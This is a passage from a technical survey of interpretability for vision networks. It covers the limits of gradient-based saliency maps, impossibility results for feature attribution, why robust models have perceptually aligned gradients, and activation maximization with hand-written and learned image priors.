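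Gradients of the probabilities do not have this problem. In both models, the gradient of $P_1$ is $2P_1(1-P_1)$ for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$. The gradient of the difference between the two logits is also unaffected, because $g$ cancels. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on VGG19, a standard image network. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heatmaps computed from the logits tended to highlight the same corner for every class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

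The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every $g$. It is therefore puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary networks show any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that training a classifier also unintentionally teaches it something about what the pictures in each class look like. If $e^{S_c(x)}$ is read as an unnormalised probability density over pictures of class $c$, the gradient of the logit points towards pictures more typical of the class.

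To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained one network with an extra term that brought this implied density closer to the real distribution of pictures, another with a term that pushed it further away, and a third with a penalty on the length of its logit gradient. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the ordinary network reached 78.01% accuracy and the others between 72.20% and 76.60%. They then replaced the pixels ranked lowest by each network's gradients with the picture's average value and measured how well its accuracy held up. Accuracy held up best for the network with the improved density and the penalised network, and worst for the network with the worsened density.

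They also used all four sets of gradients to choose which pixels to remove for the *ordinary* network. The two best sets identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This supports the idea that structured gradients reflect the data, but also counts against the pixel test as a measure of faithfulness. A map from another network can't reflect anything peculiar to the ordinary network, so it must have done well by showing which pixels matter in such photographs generally.

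Two models are guaranteed to have the same probability gradients only if their probabilities agree exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, rapid oscillation, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to a model's loss changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but its derivative by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the change in the loss would be too small to notice, but the derivative could change by 10.

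### Directions that the data leave open

Realistic inputs usually occupy only a small part of the input space, called the data manifold. Among all possible arrays of pixels, for instance, very few look like photographs. Take the simplest case, in which there are two features and every case in the data satisfies $x_1 = x_2$. The manifold is then a diagonal line. The four models below agree at every point on it, but not at $(1.1, 1)$, which lies just off the line:

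| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1.1, 1) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1.1 | (1, 0) |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 1 | 1.3 | (3, −2) |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1 | 1.05 | (0.5, 0.5) |

Each gradient describes its model correctly. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1 while $x_2$ stays fixed, the output of $3x_1 - 2x_2$ rises by 0.3. But we can't tell from the data which of these models is right, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every case. The data determine only the slope along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where every model's output rises by 1 when both features rise by 1. More generally, if two differentiable models agree on the whole manifold, their gradients have the same component along it, but the components at right angles to it can take any value.

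The difference matters as soon as an input leaves the manifold. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the readings of two thermometers in the same room, a model that outputs $x_1$ still works when the second thermometer breaks but fails when the first one does. The gradient $(1, 0)$ correctly predicts this, but it doesn't show that the first thermometer is more informative.

The training procedure determines the gradient where the data do not. Suppose we fit the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to these data by gradient descent. Because the two features are always equal, every update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. Training from weights of $(0, 0)$ therefore ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, while training from $(2.5, -2.5)$ ends at $(3, -2)$. Similarly, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black. If black is 0 and training does not also shrink all weights,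 a fully connected network's weights from those pixels keep their random initial values. The derivative at a corner pixel is then generally non-zero and depends on those values.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The first two models in the table show why. They fit the data equally well, but a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one and $x_2$ first for the other. Retraining could produce either model, so a ranking that stays the same under retraining is wrong about at least one of them, unless it declares a tie.

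### Shifting the input

The encoding of the input is another thing that can change without affecting any prediction. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two MNIST networks, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. They made the second network by changing only the biases of the first layer. If a constant vector $m$ shifts every input, then replacing the bias $b$ with $b - w\cdot m$ cancels the shift:

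$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

All later activations, and hence all predictions, are identical. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an explanation should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance. They tested a uniform shift and also a shift that added a pattern to every picture:

| Method | Same map after a uniform shift | Same map after a patterned shift |
|---|---|---|
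| Input gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input, LRP, integrated gradients with a zero baseline | no | no |
| Integrated gradients with a black baseline | yes | no |
| PatternAttribution | yes | yes |

PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate from the data which input patterns drive each unit. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

A two-pixel example shows the failure. Let the score be $x_1 + x_2$, with a white pixel $x_1 = 1$ and a black pixel $x_2 = 0$. Gradient times input gives $(1, 0)$, which attributes the whole score to the white pixel. If we subtract 1 from both pixels, they become 0 and −1, and the score $x_1 + x_2 + 2$ gives the same prediction as before. Gradient times input is now $(0, -1)$. The highlight has moved from the digit to the background because zero now means white instead of black.

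For integrated gradients, the problem comes from the baseline, not the averaging. Shifting the baseline together with the input leaves the attributions unchanged, because $(x+m)-(x'+m) = x - x'$. The "black" baseline in the table failed because Kindermans and colleagues set it to the lowest pixel value in the shifted data, which no longer matches the original black picture when the shift has a pattern. A user can therefore avoid the failure by choosing a baseline picture and encoding it the same way as the input, but gradient times input doesn't let the user choose a baseline.

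Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, because guided backpropagation passes even though its maps on ImageNet photographs hardly depend on the class.

### Small changes to the picture, and curvature

Maps can also differ when the model is fixed and only the input changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that two pictures can look identical to a person and receive the same label but have very different maps. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed the same effect for six methods and four network architectures, even when the outputs for all classes stayed nearly constant.

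Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the effect for gradients to the curvature of the surfaces on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to such a surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. On a circular contour of radius $r$, whose curvature is $1/r$, a step of length $d$ turns the gradient by $d/r$ radians. A step of 0.01 turns it by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 1 and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.01.

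Their theorem extends this to networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta u}\right)$$

Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $q$ be two nearby inputs with the same output. If the gradient doesn't vanish in between, then

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,q)$$

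where $d(p,q)$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the weights. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes useless, because the contours of a ReLU network have kinks. Two pictures that are close together in a straight line can also be far apart along a folded surface.

The theorem suggests replacing each ReLU with a softplus of small $\beta$ when computing the map. Dombrowski and colleagues report that this makes maps much more stable. For a network with a single unit, they prove that the replacement is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and a bell-shaped noise distribution. It needs only one backward pass, but like SmoothGrad, it explains a smoothed network rather than the original.

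Nielsen and colleagues call it crucial that a small change to the input should not change the attributions much if the decision stays the same. That is reasonable for an explanation of why the model chose a label, because two nearly identical pictures presumably got the label for the same reasons. It is a poor requirement for a measure of sensitivity, because if the model's sensitivity differs between the two pictures, a map that barely changes would be wrong about at least one of them.

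### What the impossibility theorem covers

People often use a feature's attribution to infer how the model's output would change if that feature moved within some interval around its present value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with a baseline can be worse than the plain gradient for this purpose, even though they don't rely on the slope at a single point.

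The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as before, except that the baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case the attributions add up to the output minus its average over that distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, because they lack at least one of these properties.

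It makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline puts at least some weight outside the interval of interest.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviours.

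Suppose a rule uses the attributions to tell apart any two behaviours inside the interval, such as "rising" and "falling". If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the rule correctly recognises each behaviour in the least favourable model that has it, then $p_A + p_B \le 1$. A coin toss achieves a sum of 1 without using the model at all.

The one-feature models $x$, $\min(2x, 1)$ and $\min(3x,\, 2-x)$ all output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so any complete attribution method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in all three. But the gradient at the input distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first model, whose output is rising there, 0 for the second, whose output is flat, and −1 for the third, whose output is falling.

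The attribution of 1 correctly gives the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, but the theorem shows that we can't infer sensitivity from this difference. Bilodeau and colleagues had practical examples of this mistake in mind, such as a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the overall survival result.

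Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, since a worst-case theorem might not reflect how attributions behave on the networks people actually train. They checked whether a single feature's attribution could predict if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The tests changed features within 10% of their range in either direction. For images, each feature was a single pixel, so we can infer little about larger regions of a picture.

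The theorem does not rule out these methods in every case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change, the gradient always distinguishes a sensitive output from an insensitive one, although "small enough" depends on the model. All of these methods work for linear models. The theorem's assumptions also exclude a baseline that lies entirely inside the interval.

The most general way to detect a model's response to a feature is to change the feature and run the model again, many times. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, testing values that are close enough together won't miss a large response. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs detect a response of more than 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms, when ten features may each change by 5% and the model's output changes no faster than its input. The number of runs needed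 grows exponentially with the number of features, so this won't work for all the pixels of a photograph at once.

### Why robust models have tidier gradients

Training can also reduce the part of the gradient that the data do not determine. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features that people notice, such as edges, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Nothing in the training procedure was meant to produce this alignment.

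Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain it by what they call off-manifold robustness: the model responds less to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it. They split the gradient into a part along the manifold, $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$, and a part at right angles to it, $\nabla^{\text{off}} f$. For very small random noise, they prove that

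$$\frac{\text{mean squared response to off-manifold noise}}{\text{mean squared response to all noise}} = \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

In the table of four models above, this ratio is 0.96 for $3x_1 - 2x_2$, 0.5 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0 for $(x_1+x_2)/2$.

Robust training methods aren't given the manifold's location, but the training data lie on it. If the loss includes a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, only that penalty separates the four models, because they all predict equally well. Their squared gradient lengths are 13, 1, 1 and 0.5. The model $(x_1+x_2)/2$ has the smallest penalty because its gradient has no off-manifold part. Removing that part doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas shrinking the part along the manifold eventually makes the predictions worse. Srinivas and colleagues make this argument informally for deep networks and acknowledge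 that they have no rigorous proof.

Their experiments fit the argument. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of three kinds of robustness training. At first, the response to off-manifold noise fell while the response to noise along the manifold barely changed. With still more robustness training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like natural image structure at an intermediate level of robustness training, as measured by their visual similarity to the output of a separate image generator. Making a model more robust therefore doesn't always make its gradients more meaningful.

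Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true distribution of every class, highlight only the parts of a picture that carry information about the label. However, the ideal classifier has no definite output off the manifold, where none of the classes has any data. To define one, they have to extend the data distribution to the rest of the input space, and they choose to use a model that removes noise from pictures. Their result therefore depends on an assumption about inputs off the manifold that the data can't confirm.

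The noisy gradient of an ordinary network and the tidy gradient of a robust one are equally faithful, because both are exact derivatives and each correctly predicts its own model's response to a sufficiently small change. The tidiness is a property of the robust model, and it may also make the gradient more useful, because *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) notes that a limit on how fast the output can change links stable predictions to stable attributions. Retraining an ordinary network for robustness produces a different model, so the tidier gradient does not help to explain the network already in use.

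The evidence that robust gradients match human perception is also weaker than the pictures make it look. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of research on adversarial robustness, observed that such claims rested mostly on visualizations. Srinivas and colleagues later introduced a similarity measure, which is an improvement, but it compares gradients with the structure of the data, not the model's behaviour. Their most direct check of behaviour used MNIST digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added to each picture. An ordinary network already responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

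That check works because the letter is unrelated to the label. When the background does predict the label, like the snow behind the polar bears, even an ideal classifier could have large gradients there. A map that left out the snow would then be less faithful, no matter how meaningful it looked.

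## Activation maximization: computation and the role of the image prior

Activation maximization repeatedly adjusts an image along the gradient of a unit's activation, but the gradient alone doesn't keep the result close to natural images. Much of the work on the method has therefore gone into the image prior, a constraint or learned image generator that does. A stronger prior makes the image easier to recognize, but it also makes it harder to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the prior.

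### The search

The basic procedure is short:

1. Choose a quantity $a(x)$ to maximize, such as a class score, the activation of one unit, or the summed activations of a channel.
2. Start from random noise or a blank image.
3. Run the picture through the network, then compute the derivative of $a$ with respect to every pixel in one backward pass.
4. Add a small multiple of this derivative to the picture.
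5. Apply the constraint, for example by shrinking all pixel values slightly or blurring the picture.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the activation reaches a chosen level or a fixed number of steps has passed.

As a formula, one round is

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ applies the constraint. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this works for any network with a computable gradient, but that in general it finds only a local maximum.

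Simonyan and colleagues wrote the constraint as a penalty on the squared length of the image:

$$\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda\,\|I\|_2^2$$

The network had been trained on photographs with the average photograph subtracted, so the optimization started from an image of zeros, and the average was added back at the end.

This problem has an exact solution for a linear model. Let the score be $w \cdot x$ with $w = (2, -1)$, and let $\lambda = 0.5$. The gradient of the objective is $w - 2\lambda x$, which is zero at $x = w/(2\lambda) = (2, -1)$. Starting from $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.5, the search moves to $(1, -0.5)$, then $(1.5, -0.75)$, then $(1.75, -0.875)$, and continues towards the optimum. Without the penalty there is no optimum, because every step adds 2.5 to the score. Halving $\lambda$ moves the optimum to $(4, -2)$, which is the same pattern at twice the contrast.

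In a nonlinear network, $\lambda$ changes the pattern too. For the small network from the first section, $S = 3 - 3\,\text{ReLU}(1-x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, the optimum is $(1, 1)$ if $\lambda = 0.5$ and $(1, 2)$ if $\lambda = 0.25$. The starting point also matters, because a search from $(0,0)$ reaches neither optimum. The second ReLU is inactive there, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero. Adding a little noise to the starting point helps only if it makes $x_2$ positive.

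Simonyan and colleagues maximized class scores rather than probabilities because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. When they tried maximizing probabilities, the pictures were less clear. Small gradients may also explain this result. With 1,000 classes, the probability of the chosen class may start around 0.001, and the gradient of the probability contains this number as a factor. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* recommends maximizing the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient lacks this factor.

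The survey's other argument for this choice is selectivity. A picture that maximizes the score for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, possibly to a higher value. The log-probability rises only if the hartebeest score rises relative to the others, so maximizing it favours features that distinguish a hartebeest from an impala. However, *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent objective that is easier to optimize gave no better pictures than the probability itself, so fading can't be the whole explanation. According to the same article, a strong learned prior removes the problem, whatever its cause.

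### High scores for unrecognizable pictures

A search with little or no constraint quickly produces pictures that resemble nothing. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) followed the gradient of a class probability in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They started from the mean image plus a little noise and stopped when the class probability reached 99.99%. People could not recognize most of the results. Penalizing the length of the image, treated as a vector, made the pictures more recognizable and slightly lowered the probabilities.

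The group got similar results without the gradient, so the gradient isn't the cause. They repeatedly mutated pictures at random, keeping the one with the highest probability for each class. When the mutations acted on a format that favours symmetry and repetition, the median probability over the 1,000 classes reached 88.11%, similar to that for real photographs. People would not have recognized the classes in these pictures. Mutating individual pixels worked less well, with a median of 21.59%, but still produced images for 45 classes with probabilities of at least 99%.

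Nguyen and colleagues explain this by noting that a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a class given an input, but need not learn $p(x)$, how plausible the input is. A classifier that tells cats from dogs by weight might put the boundary at 17 kg. It would then label a 1,000 kg animal a dog with a probability close to 1, although no dog is anywhere near that heavy. In a space with many dimensions, the region a classifier assigns to a class can be vastly larger than the part that real examples occupy, and the search can go anywhere in that region.

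The large number of pixels makes this easier. Suppose the derivatives of a score have an average absolute value of 0.01. If the score stays roughly linear, changing each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the score by about 15 without making any single pixel look unusual.

Unconstrained pictures also tend to contain fine, regular noise. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, suggest that this comes from how networks compensate for the statistics of photographs. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five filters for the finest edges. The next layer may need larger weights for the fine edges to use both kinds of information, and larger weights produce larger derivatives.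 *Feature Visualization* suggests that the noise comes from layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Both explanations are tentative, and they could both be true.

The unrecognizable pictures still reveal something about the classifier. Many of the regular ones contained a feature typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Many also repeated the same element, and removing the extra copies often lowered the probability slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned local features more than the overall structure of objects. Some of the pictures also fooled other networks. AlexNet, which has a different architecture from GoogLeNet, gave the same label to 20.7% of the pictures evolved for GoogLeNet, far more than the roughly 0.1% expected by chance.

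The group tried to train the classifier to reject such pictures by adding a class for them and retraining. On ImageNet, this lowered the median probability that new pictures reached from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference.

An unrecognizable picture thus correctly shows what raises the score, but it is a poor guide to what the network does with photographs, which is what most users want to know.

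### Constraints written by hand

Many constraints can be understood as rough substitutes for $p(x)$. The 2019 survey gives a general update with three terms:

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1\,\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial x} + \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \text{noise}$$

The first term moves the picture towards the class, the second towards realistic pictures in general, and the noise adds variety. Leaving out the second term treats all arrays of pixels as equally likely. The squared-length penalty corresponds to assuming that every pixel follows an independent normal distribution with variance $1/(2\lambda)$. This assumption makes extreme values unlikely but otherwise describes photographs poorly, because their neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

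*Blur and total variation* encourage that similarity. Yosinski and colleagues blurred the picture every few steps. Total variation instead adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, for instance as

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

and subtracts a multiple of the total from the objective. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore favours one clean edge over noise, but it still charges for the edge. Both methods suppress genuine fine detail along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs within areas but not across edges, does somewhat better.

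Yosinski and colleagues also set pixels to zero if their values were small or if they contributed little to the activation, estimated as gradient times input. This leaves the background empty instead of filling it with faint patterns. They tried 300 random combinations of their four constraints and kept four that gave recognizable pictures in different styles. Their favourite combined blurring with a very slight shrinking of pixel values and used neither of the rules that set pixels to zero.

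*Jitter* moves the picture by a few random pixels before each step, so that only patterns that activate the unit in many positions remain. For a unit with the weights $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the matching pattern gives an activation of 4, but after a shift by one pixel (with the last value moved to the front) it gives −4, so the average is zero. For the coarser weights $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, the matching pattern also gives 4, but after the shift it gives 0, so the average is 2. Jitter therefore cancels the finest patterns first. *Feature Visualization* combined shifts of up to 16 pixels with rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5%.

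*Frequency-space parametrization* adjusts the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine stripes, and the Fourier transform computes the strength and position of each one. The search adjusts these quantities on a scale that makes the broad waves easier to change. For example, one can write two neighbouring pixels as $x_1 = 10u + v$ and $x_2 = 10u - v$, where $u$ sets their shared brightness and $v$ their difference. Gradient steps in $u$ and $v$ then change the shared brightness, relative to the difference, 100 times as fast as steps in the pixels would.

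The new variables can describe the same pictures as before, so the maxima stay the same, but they change which maximum the search reaches and how soon. *Feature Visualization* reports much better pictures with this method but leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. The distinction matters little in practice, because researchers stop after a fixed number of steps (2,560 for most of the article's images), and the activation often kept rising in longer runs.

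### Units that respond to several things

A single synthesized picture can make a unit seem more specific than it is. In *Feature Visualization*, one picture made for a unit in the middle of GoogLeNet looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The article then optimizes several pictures together, adding a diversity term to the objective that penalizes similarity between them. Similarity is measured by which channels respond together in each picture. Some of the new pictures have no eyes, and their common feature is the texture of fur. Photographs that activate the unit, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble a dog's coat, also suggest that it responds to this texture.

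For another unit, the term produced images of cats, foxes and cars. No single description covers all three, and the article concludes that individual units may not be the right things to interpret.

Collections of photographs can be similarly misleading. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose nine most activating training pictures all showed human faces, but tests with a live camera and other photographs showed that it also responded to the faces of cats and lions. Another channel responded to both dogs and flowers. Its top nine pictures contained no flowers, though the synthesized pictures partly revealed that it responded to them.

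The diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and the user has to choose how different the pictures should be. The survey reports that separate runs tend to converge on similar pictures, so restarting from new noise often doesn't help. Other researchers have sorted the training photographs into groups and started one search from the average of each group.

### Searching through a generator network

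In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) replaced the handwritten constraints with a learned one. They used a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. $G$ learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations they produce in one layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The training rewarded reconstructions that matched the original's pixels, that produced similar activations, and that another network could not tell from real photographs.

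With the generator and the classifier both fixed, the search changes only the code $y$:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\,\|y\|, \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

Here $\Phi_h$ is the activation of the chosen unit $h$. The backward pass runs from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. After adjusting the code, the method clips each of its entries to between 0 and 3 standard deviations of the values that real photographs produce.

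The norm in this penalty is not squared, so its pull towards zero doesn't grow with the length of the code. In the linear example, the penalty would not create a maximum, because $w$ has a length of 2.24 and a penalty of 0.005 per unit of length can't offset the gain. The firm limit on the code comes from the clipping, which Nguyen and colleagues report substantially improved the pictures.

Researchers compared codes from four layers. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, perhaps because each entry controls only a small area and nothing coordinates the entries. The best pictures came from the first fully connected layer, whose 4,096 entries each depend on the whole photograph. These pictures had natural colours and often showed one complete object. The researchers also searched the training set for close matches and found no evidence that the generator was reproducing memorized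 photographs.

The generator limits what the pictures can reveal about a model. In the earlier example of four models that agree wherever $x_1 = x_2$, a perfect generator would be $G(y) = (y, y)$, which produces only realistic inputs. The derivative with respect to $y$ is 1 for all four models, so a search over $y$ gives identical results for $x_1$, $x_2$, $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$. A search over the features themselves would distinguish the models. For $3x_1 - 2x_2$, it would raise $x_1$ and lower $x_2$. A strong prior therefore hides the differences between models that appear only off the manifold. This helps when studying how a model treats ordinary photographs, but is a disadvantage when studying how it might fail on strange ones.

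### Does the picture show the unit or the prior?

A real generator may add details that the unit doesn't respond to. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues kept the generator fixed and changed the classifier. They trained three networks to distinguish 2,000 classes each, the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each. To make the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, so a dominant prior would have produced normal pictures for all the classes.

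The units for altered classes produced images with cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while the units for ordinary classes often produced coherent objects with realistic colours. The generator can evidently produce unnatural images when such images strongly activate the unit.

However, each network had to tell whole objects from cut-up ones, or sharp photographs from blurred ones, so its units had to be sensitive to the alteration. An ordinary classifier doesn't have to make these distinctions. The experiment shows that the generator can reproduce the arrangement of parts that a unit responds to, but not what it produces when the unit responds equally to any arrangement. In that case, the whole, well-formed object could come from the prior. This weakens the paper's claim that ordinary networks capture the global structure of objects, contrary to the earlier view that they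 learn mainly local features. The group also judged the results by eye and didn't measure how often a picture matched its class.

A further experiment asked why some classes gave only patches of texture or an object half out of the frame. Few training photographs in those classes were canonical, meaning that they showed the whole object in a typical pose:

| Classes with poor pictures | Canonical photographs | Classes with good pictures | Canonical photographs |
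|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling (a bird) | 49% |

Nguyen and colleagues moved the canonical photographs of the five poor classes into classes of their own and trained a new network. The units for the new classes produced canonical pictures, such as a whole school bus with wheels and windows. The generator could already draw a whole bus, so the earlier poor pictures probably reflected the variety of photographs the unit had learned from. The table alone is weaker evidence, since it covers ten chosen classes and "cup" and "joystick" are almost equal.

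The pictures also changed as the network trained, even though the generator stayed the same. Early in training, maximizing the "swimming trunks" unit produced pictures of people in front of a blue ocean, and it produced the garment only after about 300,000 training steps. Networks trained on 10% or 25% of the photographs produced worse pictures than one trained on all of them.

The most convincing evidence comes from cases where a synthesized input suggested a property of the model that researchers could test without the generator. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized 160-frame videos for a network that recognizes human activities. The frames did not follow smoothly from one another, which suggested that the network did not use their order. When the researchers shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's labels hardly changed. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes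 a similar case with a network that writes captions. Pictures synthesized to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed branches without birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still included a bird.

Readers also can't judge how well a published picture represents a unit by how clear the picture is. Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty weight, the number of steps and the step size by random search, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They also found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was. The published pictures are therefore not the ones that activate the units most. Yosinski and colleagues picked four of their 300 combinations in the same way. Choosing settings by eye favours pictures that match what people expect, and strengthening the prior easily produces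 them.

The prior also depends on the classifier. The best pictures came from CaffeNet, the network whose activations the generator had learned to decode. Pictures from GoogLeNet were worse, and those from ResNet-50 worse still, although both networks are more accurate classifiers than CaffeNet. Either the generator suits CaffeNet's features better, or gradients pass less well through deeper networks. Either way, comparing two architectures by their pictures would be misleading. The generator also drew the faces of people and animals badly, so a badly drawn face is not evidence that a unit ignores faces.

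### Deeper networks

Handwritten constraints avoid a generator's influence, but they stopped working as networks grew. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the frequency-space method to synthesize pictures for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. On average, the pictures contained far more fine detail than real photographs. The group had not seen this in older networks such as VGG.

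Their method, MACO, separates the strength of each wave in the picture (its magnitude) from the position of its crests (its phase). It fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over real photographs and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal F^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

where $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into a picture. The search can't add fine noise beyond the amount in an average photograph, so it needs no penalty weight and only two random alterations, cropping and added noise. Fixing the magnitudes loses little that people need for recognition, which depends mostly on phase. Fel and colleagues also average the pixel gradients collected during the search, much as SmoothGrad does, and use the result to fade out the parts of the picture that matter least.

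Fel and colleagues gave the pictures made from a residual network to six other classifiers. These recognized the intended class in 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures, compared with 20% to 64% of those from the older frequency-space method. This shows that the MACO pictures contain features that many networks associate with the class. Such recognition is less clearly a merit in an explanation, because a picture of a shortcut that only one network uses would do badly on this test. They acknowledge that showing such features may require pictures that depart from the statistics of photographs. MACO can't produce some of these pictures because it fixes the magnitude of each frequency. For example, a unit that responds most to uniform fine stripes needs a picture with nearly all its energy in one wave.

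Fel and colleagues also measured how much the constraints reduced activation. For another vision transformer, full MACO pictures had an average class score of 5.12. Without the fading, cropping and noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the pictures were less like real photographs of the class. A lower score doesn't always come with more plausible pictures, however. The older method with its usual alterations scored only 3.22, and its pictures were less plausible than those from full MACO. The group also tested whether the pictures helped people predict a network's responses, and the next section covers studies of this kind.

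### New targets, from sparse features to brains

Work from 2025 mostly applies these tools to new targets. *SALVE* (2025) maximizes the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units, which is one way to deal with units that respond to both cats and cars. It uses familiar constraints, namely a penalty on pixel values, total variation and random transformations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) identifies the units that contribute to a prediction and uses MACO to maximize the sum of their activations, as a step towards explaining the prediction in words. Maximizing a sum can leave some of the units out of the image. When Nguyen and colleagues maximized the sum of two units in 2016, the one that was easier to activate often dominated, so a search for "bell pepper" and "candle" might show only a pepper. To prevent this, they had to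 add a penalty on the difference between the two activations.

Text is harder to optimize than pictures because tokens can't change by small amounts. One can follow the gradient in the space of embeddings, but the result will usually match no actual token. Alternatively, one can use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a token that has embedding $e$ with one that has embedding $e'$:

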